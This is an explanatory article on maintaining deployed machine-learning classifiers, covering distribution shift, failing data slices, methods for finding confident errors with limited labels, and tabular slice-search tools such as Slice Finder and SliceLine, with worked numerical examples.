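# Maintaining Deployed AI Models: Finding Failing Data Slices and Testing Robustness to Corruptions

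## What maintaining a deployed model involves

Maintaining a machine-learning model means keeping it reliable after its release, when people or other software rely on it for tasks such as flagging suspicious payments, forecasting demand or helping to read scans. *Monitoring and Maintenance* (Cooper, 2021), a lecture for a Stanford course, divides this work into two parts. Monitoring means tracking statistics about the system to understand its behaviour and surroundings, and maintenance, in the narrow sense, means updating the system to improve it or correct a failure.

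A model can become useless without any change to its code, so the need for maintenance is easy to miss. Huyen (2022), in notes for the same course, describes a company that paid consultants to build a model for restocking groceries. The company was very happy with it at first, but a year later the model was overestimating demand for some items, which expired, and underestimating demand for others, which lost the company sales. Staff corrected the forecasts by hand until the forecasts became too poor to use. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, call this silent failure, where the software keeps running but returns wrong decisions.

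### Training, testing and confidence scores

Much of the research on failing models concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam". Developers build a classifier from labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the right answers. They set some examples aside as a test set, because a model that had merely memorised its training examples would get all of those right. They often set aside a further portion, the validation set, for choosing between versions of the model. An algorithm then uses the remaining examples, the training set, to adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) in many small steps, so that its answers come closer to the labels. Developers run the finished model on the test set only at the end, and the share of answers it gets right is its test accuracy.

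For each input, a classifier usually returns a number between 0 and 1 for each class, and the numbers add up to 1. The class with the largest number is the model's answer, and that number is its confidence score. Operators use the score to decide which answers need review. For example, they might accept every answer above 0.9 and send the rest to a person. In a well-calibrated model, nine in ten answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right, but ordinary training does not guarantee calibration, especially on unfamiliar inputs. Operators who rely on such a threshold will accept wrong answers that have high confidence, which researchers call unknown unknowns.

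Test accuracy estimates how well a model will do on new data from the same source as the test set. Lecture slides from mlfoundations (2021) give the example of a classifier that scores 83% on its test set and should then score about 82 to 84% on such data. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy men of that age, so it collected blood from university students instead. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, and a test set from the same two groups would have shown high accuracy, but these differences would not separate sick from healthy men among real patients.

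Even without a mistake that large, a model's accuracy on one dataset does not carry over to another, however similar, according to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Rankings carry over much better, at least among image classifiers, so the model that does better on one dataset tends to do better on the next. A benchmark can therefore help a hospital choose between two classifiers but still be a poor guide to how often the chosen one will err on the hospital's own scans.

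### How the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A shift that develops over time after release is usually called drift. Researchers sort shifts by which probabilities change. If *x* is the input and *y* is the correct label, P(*x*) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(*y*) is how often each class occurs, and P(*y*|*x*) is the probability of a label given the input.

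In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes while P(*y*|*x*) stays the same. Huyen's example is a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Its developers train it on recordings from quiet hospital rooms and then release it as a phone app, where recordings start late and contain noise from traffic and television. The link between cough and illness is the same, but the training data contained no recordings like these.

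Label shift, also known as prior probability shift, is a change in the class frequencies P(*y*) while P(*x*|*y*), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays fixed. For example, flu becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms stay the same. If 80% of people with flu and 10% of people without it have a fever, and 5% of a clinic's patients have flu in summer, then a patient with a fever has flu with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. If the share of patients with flu rises to 30% in winter, that probability rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. A model that still gives summer confidence scores will miss many winter cases.

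Concept shift is a change in P(*y*|*x*), the relation between input and label, so that an answer that used to be right becomes wrong. Huyen notes that before the pandemic, people who searched for "Wuhan" probably wanted travel information. Afterwards, the right results were pages about the origin of COVID-19.

These definitions can overlap. The flu example also changes P(*y*|*x*), as a by-product of the change in class frequencies, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that covariate shift and label shift can overlap unless a further assumption separates them. Usage also varies. Huyen uses "concept drift" only for cases in which P(*x*) stays the same, whereas *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) includes cases in which several of these quantities change together, and says there is no reason to think such cases are rare.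 Real examples can also be hard to classify. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives an example of covariate shift in which wages rise and an old rule for turning income into a credit rating slowly fails. But if the same salary now buys less, it probably also indicates a different credit risk, which would be concept shift.

The classification still matters in practice because it determines what an operator can detect. Covariate shift is visible in the inputs alone, but concept shift may not be. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same, so an operator could not discover the change without new labels.

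### A failing slice behind a good average

A model can also fail on part of its data from the first day, without any shift. A slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property, such as images of white dogs or loan applicants under 25. Leest and colleagues list "power users", customers with more than 20 sessions a week, as one slice.

Take a classifier and 1,000 test cases, of which 60 belong to one slice.

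| | Cases | Errors | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The slice | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| All other cases | 940 | 20 | 97.9% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

The slice holds 6% of the cases but 60% of the errors, and if the task is a yes-or-no question, the model does no better there than random guessing. A developer who looks only at the bottom row would miss this and think the model is good. Overall accuracy is the average of the slice accuracies, weighted by each slice's share of the cases, so the model can do very badly on a small slice without lowering the total much. If it got 36 of the 60 cases wrong instead of 30, overall accuracy would fall only from 95% to 94.4%.

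Each group's share of the cases can change, though. Suppose the product becomes popular with the people in the slice, and their share grows from 6% to 30%. Accuracy within each group stays the same, but overall accuracy falls to 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 97.9%, or about 83.5%. The model had this weakness before release, but the covariate shift makes it look to the operator like a sudden decline.

The 30 errors form a systematic error, one that recurs across a slice. If the 50 errors were spread at random, a group of 60 would contain about three. Thirty is far more than chance would produce, so anyone who checked this group would notice the problem at once. The hard part is knowing which group to check. A dataset with a few dozen attributes allows thousands of combinations, and some small groups look bad by chance. If errors occur at random at a rate of 5%, about one in twelve groups of ten will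 contain two or more, an apparent error rate of at least 20%. A search through thousands of groups has to separate the true failures from many such flukes.

### The maintenance cycle

Maintenance runs in a loop of five steps: notice a decline, locate the data slice where it occurs, find the cause, repair it, and check that the repair broke nothing else. Published versions differ in the details. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a 2026 review of 94 academic and industry sources by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, describes six stages, starting with defining what to monitor. Leest and colleagues held seven focus-group sessions with 37 practitioners and also arrived at six activities, including detecting a fault, locating it and finding its root cause.

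How soon anyone notices a decline depends mostly on how soon true labels arrive. A navigation app learns the real travel time at the end of each trip. Huyen writes that a bank may wait one to three months for customers to dispute a fraudulent charge, and that by then a faulty model may have let through enough fraud to bankrupt a small business. Until labels arrive, operators can monitor the mix of the model's predictions or statistically compare new inputs with old ones (drift detection). But a change in the inputs may do no harm, and Naveed and colleagues stress that detecting drift doesn't show what caused it or what its consequences are.

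Finding the failing slice narrows down the problem. In four of the seven sessions that Leest and colleagues held, teams already tracked figures separately for groups such as countries or customer segments. This works for groups that someone defined in advance.

Identifying the slice where a model fails doesn't by itself explain the failure. If a model fails on white dogs, the training set may contain too few of them, annotators may have mislabelled them, or most of the pictures may come from one bad camera. Often the fault lies outside the model. Huyen cites two Google engineers who reviewed 96 breakdowns of a large machine-learning pipeline and found that 60 had causes not directly related to machine learning. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues that a data-processing filter had been discarding a quarter of the data for a few months before the team noticed. Isolating the root cause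 was the most frequently reported challenge in Naveed and colleagues' tally, with 31 sources mentioning it.

The repair should follow from the cause, whether that means fixing the filter, correcting the labels, collecting more pictures of white dogs and retraining, or going back to an earlier version. *AI Maintenance* (Chen and Das, 2023) compares maintaining a model to looking after a car. It matches the collision test with a robustness assessment during development, health monitoring with tracking the model's behaviour in use, wheel alignment with calibration, and the response to a flat tyre with fast adaptation. Its "AI model inspector" tests a model, diagnoses its risks, modifies it and then repeats the same tests. The paper illustrates this routine with worked examples but does not measure whether it keeps models reliable. The comparison also has limits. A car declines because its parts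 wear out, whereas a deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed while the world around it changes. Retraining can also alter the model's answer to any input, whereas changing a tyre does not affect the brakes.

That is the reason for the last step. Suppose a retrained version of the classifier in the table removes 20 of the slice's 30 errors but makes 20 new ones elsewhere. Accuracy on the slice rises from 50% to 83%, while overall accuracy stays at 95%. Whether this is an improvement depends on whom the 20 new errors affect, which developers can find out only by comparing the two versions case by case. Cooper describes one way to do this, a shadow release, in which the new model runs alongside the old one on live inputs. Users see only the old model's answers, and the developers log the new model's results.

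### Where slice discovery and corruption benchmarks fit

Slice discovery methods help with the second step. These algorithms search for groups with high error when nobody has labelled the groups in advance. In a table of loan applications, such a method can combine columns, such as age under 25 and income below some threshold. Photographs have no such columns, so methods for images and text usually work with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, arranged so that similar inputs lie close together. A cluster of errors in that space is a candidate slice, which a person or another program must then describe in words. The description gives developers a starting point for finding the cause. Developers can also run these methods on test data before release, since a slice like the one in the table fails from the beginning.

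Corruption benchmarks are part of the check before the first release and at each update. A common corruption is a degradation of the input that no attacker chose, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. Chen and Das attribute such corruptions to measurement and device errors, and Dive into Deep Learning mentions traffic cameras whose lenses slowly deteriorate. To build a benchmark, researchers take test images with known labels, degrade them with software and measure how much accuracy the model loses. ImageNet-C is the best-known example. This in effect creates a covariate shift, because adding fog to a photo of a dog changes the image without changing its correct label.

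A corruption benchmark contains none of the operator's live inputs, so it cannot show that a deployed model has begun to decline. It also covers only the degradations its designers thought of. A slice discovery method looks for weaknesses that nobody specified in advance, but only in the data it is given. It cannot detect a problem with fog, for example, if the data contain no foggy pictures.

### Why the kind of evidence matters

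Researchers can't tell whether a slice discovery method has found a model's failing slices unless they know what those slices are, so they often create a failure on purpose. They might remove nearly all white dogs from a training set, train a classifier, confirm that it fails on white dogs, and then see whether the method returns that group. Because they know the right answer, they can count hits and misses over hundreds of trials. The task may be too easy, though, because planted slices usually correspond to an attribute that the dataset already records, while real failures may be subtler, may overlap, or may have no ready name. Artificial corruptions involve a similar tradeoff, since the experimenter knows exactly what happened to each image but not whether computed fog affects a model as real fog does.

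Reports from the field describe realistic conditions, but it can be hard to tell from them what caused a change in results, because the customers, the data pipeline and the model may all change in the same month. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues how hard it was to attribute a shift in business figures to a change of model. Some teams run the model on a portion of traffic without acting on its predictions. This gives them part of the control of an experiment, because they can see what happens when the predictions aren't acted on. Regulation or business risk prevented other teams in the study from doing this.

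Evidence from live systems is also scarce. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation in live production. Most of the 45 are non-academic sources, largely the websites of monitoring tools.

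## Searching for confident errors with a limited labelling budget

Suppose developers train a classifier to tell cats from dogs, but every dog in the training images is black and every cat is white or brown. Colour alone separates the two classes, so the classifier may learn to ignore other differences, such as noses, whiskers and eyes. It will then confidently label a white dog as a cat. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* to introduce what was, to their knowledge, the first algorithm for finding such errors.

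This makes the white dog an unknown unknown. Wrong predictions made with low confidence are known unknowns, and a confidence threshold catches many of them. The usual methods for choosing which cases to label don't help find white dogs. Most come from active learning, in which developers request labels for the cases where the model's confidence is lowest and then retrain it on those labels. A white dog with a confidence of 0.95 would be among the last cases chosen.

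### Paying people to find the errors

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost had earlier left the search to people in *Beat the Machine* (2011). Their example is a firm that screens web pages for hate speech so that advertisements don't appear next to it. Less than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of page, a reviewer who checks random pages has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the classifier passed as harmless. Those 20,000 will also include about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier flagged.

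Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit web pages that the classifier would get wrong. In the first version, workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours for human judges to check each page, so they couldn't tell how well they were doing. The next version showed them the classifier's answer immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find, and some submitted random pages and claimed the classifier was wrong. The final version had a separate task for each kind of error and paid up to 50 cents per error, in proportion to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

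The hate speech classifier mislabelled 27% of the pages players submitted, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. For a second classifier, for adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors players found were pages the classifier had labelled harmless with 100% confidence. These rates leave out the time players spent looking for pages, so they don't show that finding errors through the game takes less effort than random checks.

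Later projects still relied on people to search for errors. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 contest that rewarded participants for finding images that leading models misclassified. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) describes a method that gives searchers more help. An algorithm generates simple rules that approximate when a model is confident, and crowd workers then challenge those rules.

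### The search problem

Lakkaraju and colleagues reverse this division of labour. An algorithm chooses cases from a pool of unlabelled data, and a person only labels them. The algorithm needs the model's answer and confidence score for each case, but not the training data or the model's inner workings. The researchers had in mind users such as courts and hospitals, which often have access to neither.

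The user first chooses a confidence threshold and a critical class, which is a class for which false positives are harmful. The pool contains every test case that the model assigned to that class with confidence above the threshold. If the critical class is "cat", the pool contains every image that the model confidently labelled as a cat, and the errors to find are the white dogs among them. Black cats that the model mistook for dogs are outside the pool, and finding them would require a second search with "dog" as the critical class.

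An oracle, usually a person, gives the true label of any case on request. The budget *B* is the number of requests the user can afford. Each request for a case *x* has a utility:

*u*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) − γ × cost(*x*)

Here *e*(*x*) is 1 if the label shows that the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. The labelling cost and its weight, γ, both lie between 0 and 1. With a cost of 1 and γ = 0.2, a label that reveals an error has a utility of 0.8, and one that confirms the model's answer has a utility of −0.2. The algorithm must pick *B* cases, one at a time, to maximise their total utility.

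### Grouping similar cases

If two images have similar features and the model gave both the same label with similar confidence, it probably used similar logic for both, so if one label turns out to be wrong, the other is worth checking. The first step of the method, Descriptive Space Partitioning, therefore divides the pool into groups of similar images that were given the same label with similar confidence.

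It starts from a long list of candidate patterns, which a standard algorithm for mining frequent patterns can supply. A pattern is a set of conditions joined by "and", like the earlier example of loan applicants who are under 25 and have a low income. For images, the conditions concern the presence or absence of super-pixels, which are small patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each pattern *q* receives a weight made up of five terms:

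- *g*₁ is the total distance between the features of the pattern's cases and their average, which is small if the cases are alike.
- *g*₂ is the total distance between those cases and the averages of all other patterns, which is large if the group is distinct.
- *g*₃ is the same as *g*₁, but for confidence scores.
- *g*₄ is the same as *g*₂, but for confidence scores.
- *g*₅ is the number of conditions in the pattern.

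*g*(*q*) = λ₁*g*₁ − λ₂*g*₂ + λ₃*g*₃ − λ₄*g*₄ + λ₅*g*₅

The λs set the importance of each term. The goal is a set of patterns that covers every case in the pool at the lowest total weight. The last term favours short patterns because people have to read them. For example, if one pattern contains many errors, a user can stop the model from answering on inputs that fit it.

This is a weighted set cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large instance exactly in reasonable time. Lakkaraju and colleagues use a greedy method that repeatedly adds the pattern covering the most uncovered cases per unit of weight. For example, it adds a pattern that covers 30 new cases at weight 10 before one that covers 40 at weight 20. It stops when every case has a group, and a case that fits several patterns goes to the one with the nearest average.

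For set cover, the greedy total is at most about ln *N* times the lowest possible total, where *N* is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases, ln *N* is 6.9, so the greedy total could be about seven times the lowest possible. The guarantee also assumes positive weights. Two of the five terms here have minus signs, so it applies only if the λs keep each pattern's weight above zero. Even then, it covers only how tidy the groups are, not whether the model's errors are concentrated in a few of them.

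### Choosing the next case to label

After the first step, the user has groups but does not know which contain errors. Each time the algorithm requests a label, it must choose between a group that has already yielded errors and one it has barely sampled. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts.

The second step, an algorithm named Bandit for Unknown Unknowns (UUB), begins by querying one random case from each group. From then on it computes a score for every group at every step and queries a random case from the group with the highest score:

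score = average utility so far + √(2 log *W* / *w*)

In UCB, the standard algorithm of this type, *w* is the number of queries the group has received and *W* is the total across all groups. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that is large for groups with few queries, so the algorithm doesn't stop sampling a group after one unlucky draw.

UCB assumes that each machine's average payout stays the same. In a group of test cases, the error rate among the remaining cases can change, because the algorithm never queries the same case twice. If a group of 20 cases contains 8 errors, the first query has a 40% chance of finding one. If the first ten queries find six errors, two remain among the other ten cases, and the chance falls to 20%.

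An existing variant, discounted UCB, handles changing payouts by reducing the weight of every past reward by a constant factor at each step. This also discounts rewards from groups that the algorithm hasn't queried since, where nothing has changed. In UUB, a reward loses weight only when the algorithm queries the same group again. For a group of *n* cases, the weight at time *t* of a reward seen at an earlier time *j* is:

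weight = (*n* − queries to the group up to *t*) / (*n* − queries to the group up to *j*)

In a group of 20 cases, the reward from the fifth query has a weight of (20 − 10) / (20 − 5) = 0.67 once the group has received 10 queries. If the algorithm then queries other groups, the weight stays at 0.67. UUB uses these weights in the average and also sums them to get *w* and *W*. After ten queries to this group, *w* is about 7.2 instead of 10, which slightly increases the uncertainty bonus.

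The formula is a heuristic. The algorithm draws cases from a group at random, so early and late answers are equally informative about the remaining cases, and probability theory gives no reason to trust the late ones more. Experiments are needed to show whether the weighting helps.

The share of errors among the queried examples will usually be higher than the model's overall error rate, because the algorithm is designed to return to groups with many errors. Estimating the overall rate requires a separate random sample.

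### Results on four datasets

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. For three, they caused the failure by removing groups from the training data. For the fourth, they tested the model on a different kind of product from the one it was trained on.

| Dataset | Training data | Critical class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 sentences from film reviews | Random subgroups of negative sentences removed | Positive |
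| 10,000 subjective or objective sentences about films | Random subgroups removed | Objective |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Electronics only, with books as the test | Positive |
| 25,000 images of cats and dogs | Only black dogs, and only cats that are not black | Cat |

The confidence threshold was 0.65 and the budget was 20% of the pool. The main results are for decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions.

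Entropy was used to measure how concentrated the errors were in a few groups. It is 0 if all errors are in one group and 3 bits if they are spread evenly over eight. Each partition was compared with a random one that had the same number and sizes of groups. Descriptive Space Partitioning gave an entropy 32–37% lower than the matching random partition. For comparison, spreading errors evenly over four groups instead of eight lowers entropy by 33%, from 3 bits to 2. Three versions of k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, produced higher entropy on every dataset.

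They judged UUB by its regret, which is the utility lost compared with always querying the best group. Given the same groups, UUB had the lowest regret of all the bandit algorithms on the images and on both sets of film sentences. On the Amazon reviews, discounted UCB with a factor of 0.5 did slightly better, but its results depended on the factor, and a user wouldn't know in advance which one to choose.

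The full two-step method had lower regret on all four datasets than simpler strategies, including picking cases at random, picking the least confident predictions, and picking the cases least similar to the training data. The last of these uses the training data, which UUB does not have access to. On the image data, UUB made many queries to a group of brown dogs and to a group of white chihuahuas, until none of the chihuahuas were left. It made few queries to a group of white cats. White cats were in the model's training data, and the model mostly classified them correctly.

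Lakkaraju and colleagues state that their method assumes errors cluster and the available features can describe the clusters. If either assumption is false, no algorithm of this kind can do better than blind search. The entropy results support both assumptions, but clusters were almost guaranteed in three of the four datasets because the experimenters removed whole groups that the features could describe. The Amazon reviews are a better test, since nobody chose which book reviews the model would get wrong. Errors were concentrated there too, although it was the only dataset on which UUB didn't come first among the bandits.

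### Rewarding a variety of errors

The utility function gives the same reward for every error. Finding fifty errors on white chihuahuas scores the same as finding ten examples of each of five different faults, and the chihuahuas are easier to find after the first few. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, argue that this leaves users with an incomplete picture of a model's weaknesses. They add that the function doesn't reward finding the full extent of a fault, or distinguish an isolated error from one in a region where many inputs lie.

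In their alternative, a found error "covers" the test cases around it. The utility of a set of queries is:

*U* = sum over all test cases *x* of *c*(*x*) × (similarity of *x* to the nearest error found)

Here *c*(*x*) is the model's confidence in its answer for *x*, and similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as distance increases. Suppose the pool contains two groups of 100 cases each, all with a confidence of 0.9, and the similarity is 0.8 within a group and 0 between groups. The first error found in one group adds 100 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 72. A second error in that group adds almost nothing, but the first error in the other group adds another 72. If the other group had only 10 cases, its first error would add 7.2.

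The search is again greedy. For each unlabelled case, the algorithm multiplies the estimated probability that the model is wrong by the coverage an error there would add, then requests a label for the case with the highest product. It begins with probabilities based on the model's confidence and updates them, cluster by cluster, as labels arrive.

Bansal and Weld rebuilt the four datasets because the original code and data were not public. Their search scored 24–46% better than UUB on coverage, on average, depending on the dataset. It achieved about 61% of the utility of a greedy search that knows in advance where all the errors are. The comparison with UUB favours their search, as they acknowledge, because UUB doesn't try to maximise coverage. Their examples are more persuasive. For their image model, which had seen no black cats in training, even the best bandit policy mostly returned near-identical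 pictures of striped tabbies by a cage, while their search found a mixed set.

Those tabbies also show a problem with planted errors. The experimenters had removed black cats, but the model also failed on tabbies. A study that gave credit only for finding black cats would have counted the tabbies as false alarms.

The search also reached different shares of the upper limit, from 74% on the Amazon reviews to 48% on the images. One possible reason is that the second assumption may have held less well for images. The search measured their similarity on raw pixel values (compressed to fewer dimensions), and two photos of the same kind of cat can have very different pixels. The experiment did not test this explanation.

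### Errors that a calibrated model should make

A threshold of 0.65 is low for a "confident" prediction, because a calibrated model is wrong on 35% of the cases to which it gives a confidence of 0.65. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that finding those errors shows only that the model works as expected. If 200 queries have an average confidence of 0.8, about 40 should be errors even when the model is calibrated. Maurer and Bennette would rather find overconfidence, where the model errs more often than its scores imply.

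The objection holds for raw counts, but a calibrated model can still make systematic errors. If a model labels 90 white cats and 10 white dogs "cat" with a confidence of 0.9, it is perfectly calibrated on these 100 animals but wrong about every white dog. Errors matter when they exceed expectations within a group that a user can describe. At this confidence, one error would be expected among the white dogs, and the model makes ten.

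Maurer and Bennette also reran the coverage-based search on the data that Bansal and Weld had released, using 1,000 random samples of 1,000 cases and 100 queries per search. On all four datasets, querying the least confident predictions achieved higher coverage than the search designed to maximise it. Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite on all four. The rerun is stronger evidence because it averages over many starting points. Maurer and Bennette attribute the problem to the coverage formula, which multiplies by the confidence of the cases near an error and not by the confidence of the error. An algorithm can therefore score well by collecting many low-confidence errors, which are easy to find.

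Their own utility function assigns a value of log(1/(1 − *c*)) to an error made with confidence *c*, which is 1.05 at a confidence of 0.65 and 3.0 at 0.95. It subtracts the average distance from all test cases to the nearest error found, to spread out the search. The algorithm uses a logistic regression on the features and the confidence score to estimate the probability of an error, and refits the regression after each query.

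The methods maximise different things, so they are compared by the ratio of errors found to errors predicted by the confidence scores. One hundred queries at a confidence of 0.95 should yield five errors, so finding fifteen would give a ratio of 3. On the two sets of film sentences, where the models were most overconfident just above the threshold, all the methods had similar ratios. On the Amazon reviews and the images, the new search usually did best. Its median ratio on the images was 1.2 times that of the coverage-based search and 1.6 times that of UUB.

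This measure matches what the new search was built to find, just as coverage matched the aims of Bansal and Weld. The results therefore don't show which method an operator should use. That depends on whether the operator needs to know about overconfidence, for example to decide whether to accept every answer above 0.95 confidence, or wants a list of the model's different faults.

### Searching for patterns of failure

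In *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2023) aim to establish that groups of errors exist, which none of these utility functions requires. They link two cases if each is among the other's nearest neighbours in the model's embedding. They define a failure pattern as a connected cluster of at least *M* misclassified cases, and set *M* to 10 in their experiments. The definition has no critical class or confidence threshold, so it also includes low-confidence errors (known unknowns).

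The algorithm requests labels in batches of 25. For each unlabelled case, it estimates the probability that the case belongs to a pattern the search has not yet confirmed, and this estimate rises when errors are found nearby. Once a cluster reaches ten errors, the algorithm treats the cases in it as correctly classified, which moves the search elsewhere. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how it picks each batch, from selecting only likely errors at 0 to only spreading out its queries at 1.

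The tests used 15 image datasets, each with about 6,000 cases and between 572 and 1,612 errors. Most errors belonged to a pattern in some datasets and were scattered in others. The table gives the average share of patterns each method had found after labelling 20% of the cases, about 1,200 images.

| Method | Mostly scattered errors | Intermediate | Mostly clustered errors | All 15 datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
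| Random choice | 0% | 2% | 16% | 6% |
| Likely errors only (0) | 29% | 31% | 38% | 33% |
| Even mixture (0.5) | 14% | 27% | 52% | 31% |
| Spread only (1) | 0% | 5% | 15% | 7% |

Two active-learning methods, run without their usual retraining, found 2% of the patterns. Random selection required labelling 33% of a dataset on average to find even one pattern, while the best versions of the new search required 11%. This is a large reduction, but the new search still needed more than 600 labels to find the first pattern and missed two-thirds of the patterns after 1,200. Few teams could do this regularly in a hospital where each label takes a specialist's time.

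On the hardest dataset, only about one error in eight belonged to a pattern, and no method found any pattern within the 20% budget. The version that targeted likely errors had to label 76% of the cases before it confirmed one, compared with 55% for random choice, presumably because it kept querying errors that belonged to no pattern. On another dataset, the same version found individual errors much faster than random choice but was slow to find the patterns. Versions that also spread out their queries found all the patterns there after labelling about 40% of the cases.

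Even these figures may be optimistic. Nguyen and Nguyen defined the true patterns by distance in the same embedding that their algorithm searches, so the features were certain to describe the clusters. They also set the number of neighbours separately for each dataset, to get a range from scattered to clustered errors. The 15 datasets therefore show how the search performs at different degrees of clustering, but not how strongly errors cluster in a typical deployed model. They do show pictures from four patterns in one dataset, and each pattern has a recognisable theme, such as dark backgrounds or photos taken at a tilt.

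## Finding failing slices in tabular data

The searches in the previous section require labelling each example they use. Often, though, a team already has a labelled validation set, such as last year's loan applications and their outcomes, and can compute the model's error on every row. If the data form a table with named columns, every combination of column values, such as "age under 25 and self-employed", is a candidate slice. The large number of combinations makes the search difficult.

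A table with 10 columns, each with five possible values, has 50 slices defined by one condition, 1,125 by two and 15,000 by three. Allowing any number of conditions gives 6¹⁰ − 1, or about 60 million, because each column either takes one of its five values or is left out. A search has to avoid examining most of these slices and still filter out those that seem to fail only by chance.

### Slice Finder

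Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a tool named Slice Finder. It compares the model's average loss on a slice *S* with its average loss on all other rows, *S*′. Loss is a number that says how wrong a prediction is. The tool first computes an effect size:

effect size = √2 × (loss on *S* − loss on *S*′) / √(σ²_S + σ²_S′)

Here σ² is the variance of the loss within each group. An effect size of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

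The second check, Welch's t-test, asks whether chance could explain the difference:

*t* = (loss on *S* − loss on *S*′) / √(σ²_S/|*S*| + σ²_S′/|*S*′|)

The group sizes |*S*| and |*S*′| appear only in the formula for *t*. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 rows, and each error counts as a loss of 1. A slice of 500 rows with 200 errors has an effect size of 0.79 and a *t* of 14.3. A slice of five rows with two errors has the same error rate and a similar effect size, 0.74, but its *t* is only 1.4, which chance could easily produce.

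The search tries short slice descriptions before long ones. It starts with slices defined by a single condition, keeps those whose effect size reaches a user-set threshold, and tests them for significance, largest slice first. If a slice passes, the tool reports it and doesn't extend it. If a slice fails either check, the tool adds one more condition to it in the next round. The search stops once it has found as many slices as the user asked for.

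This rule favours slices that are large and easy to understand. But if "self-employed" passes, the tool never checks "self-employed and under 25", where the model may be much worse. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) object in *SliceLine* that the rule might hide the most interesting slices.

### Controlling false alarms

A test at the 5% level flags a harmless slice 5% of the time, so 1,000 harmless slices yield about 50 false alarms. Even eight independent tests have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, each slice has to be significant at the 0.005% level, so the correction misses many real failures. It also requires the number of tests in advance, which isn't fixed in Slice Finder because the user can ask for more slices at any time.

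Slice Finder uses α-investing instead. The search starts with a budget of false-alarm probability, draws on it for each test, and regains some whenever a test identifies a slice as failing. This keeps the expected number of false alarms below a chosen fraction, such as 5%, of the expected number of slices reported. Slice Finder uses the whole budget on each test because it assumes that the large slices it tests first are the most likely to be real failures. If they aren't, little of the budget is left for later tests.

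Chung and colleagues planted failures in synthetic and census data by flipping each label in randomly chosen slices with 50% probability. Slice Finder's search recovered the affected rows more accurately than a decision tree, which can't return overlapping slices, and much more accurately than clustering.

They also ran it on the census data without planted errors, where a random forest predicted whether each of 30,000 people earned more than $50,000. These were the first five slices:

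| Slice | Rows | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Married, living with spouse | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Capital gain of exactly 3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Capital gain of exactly 4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |

The first three slices describe the same problem, since husbands and wives are married people. A user who asks for five slices may get far fewer than five separate problems.

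Searching 1/128 of the rows was about a hundred times faster and gave nearly the same result, with an accuracy of 0.88 relative to the full search. But accuracy in these experiments is measured by counting rows, so the largest slices dominate it. A sample that small has about 230 rows and would include, on average, less than one of the 94 people in the fourth slice.

In all these experiments, Chung and colleagues assumed that every slice was significant. They tested false-alarm control separately, and α-investing was slightly better than Bonferroni and another standard correction at identifying the right slices.

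### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm wanted a search that guarantees finding the worst slices. That requires a single definition of "worst", so they combine error and size into one score. For a table with *n* rows:

score = weight × (average error in *S* / average error overall − 1) − (1 − weight) × (*n* / |*S*| − 1)

The first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. The whole dataset scores 0, and SliceLine returns only slices that score above 0.

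The average error across the 10,000 rows above is 0.10. At a weight of 0.95, the larger of two slices scores 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 19 = 1.90, and the smaller scores 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 199 = −3.30.

| Slice | Average error | Effect size | Score at weight 0.95 | Score at weight 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 rows | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.90 | 2.78 |
| 50 rows | 0.80 | 2.00 | −3.30 | 4.94 |

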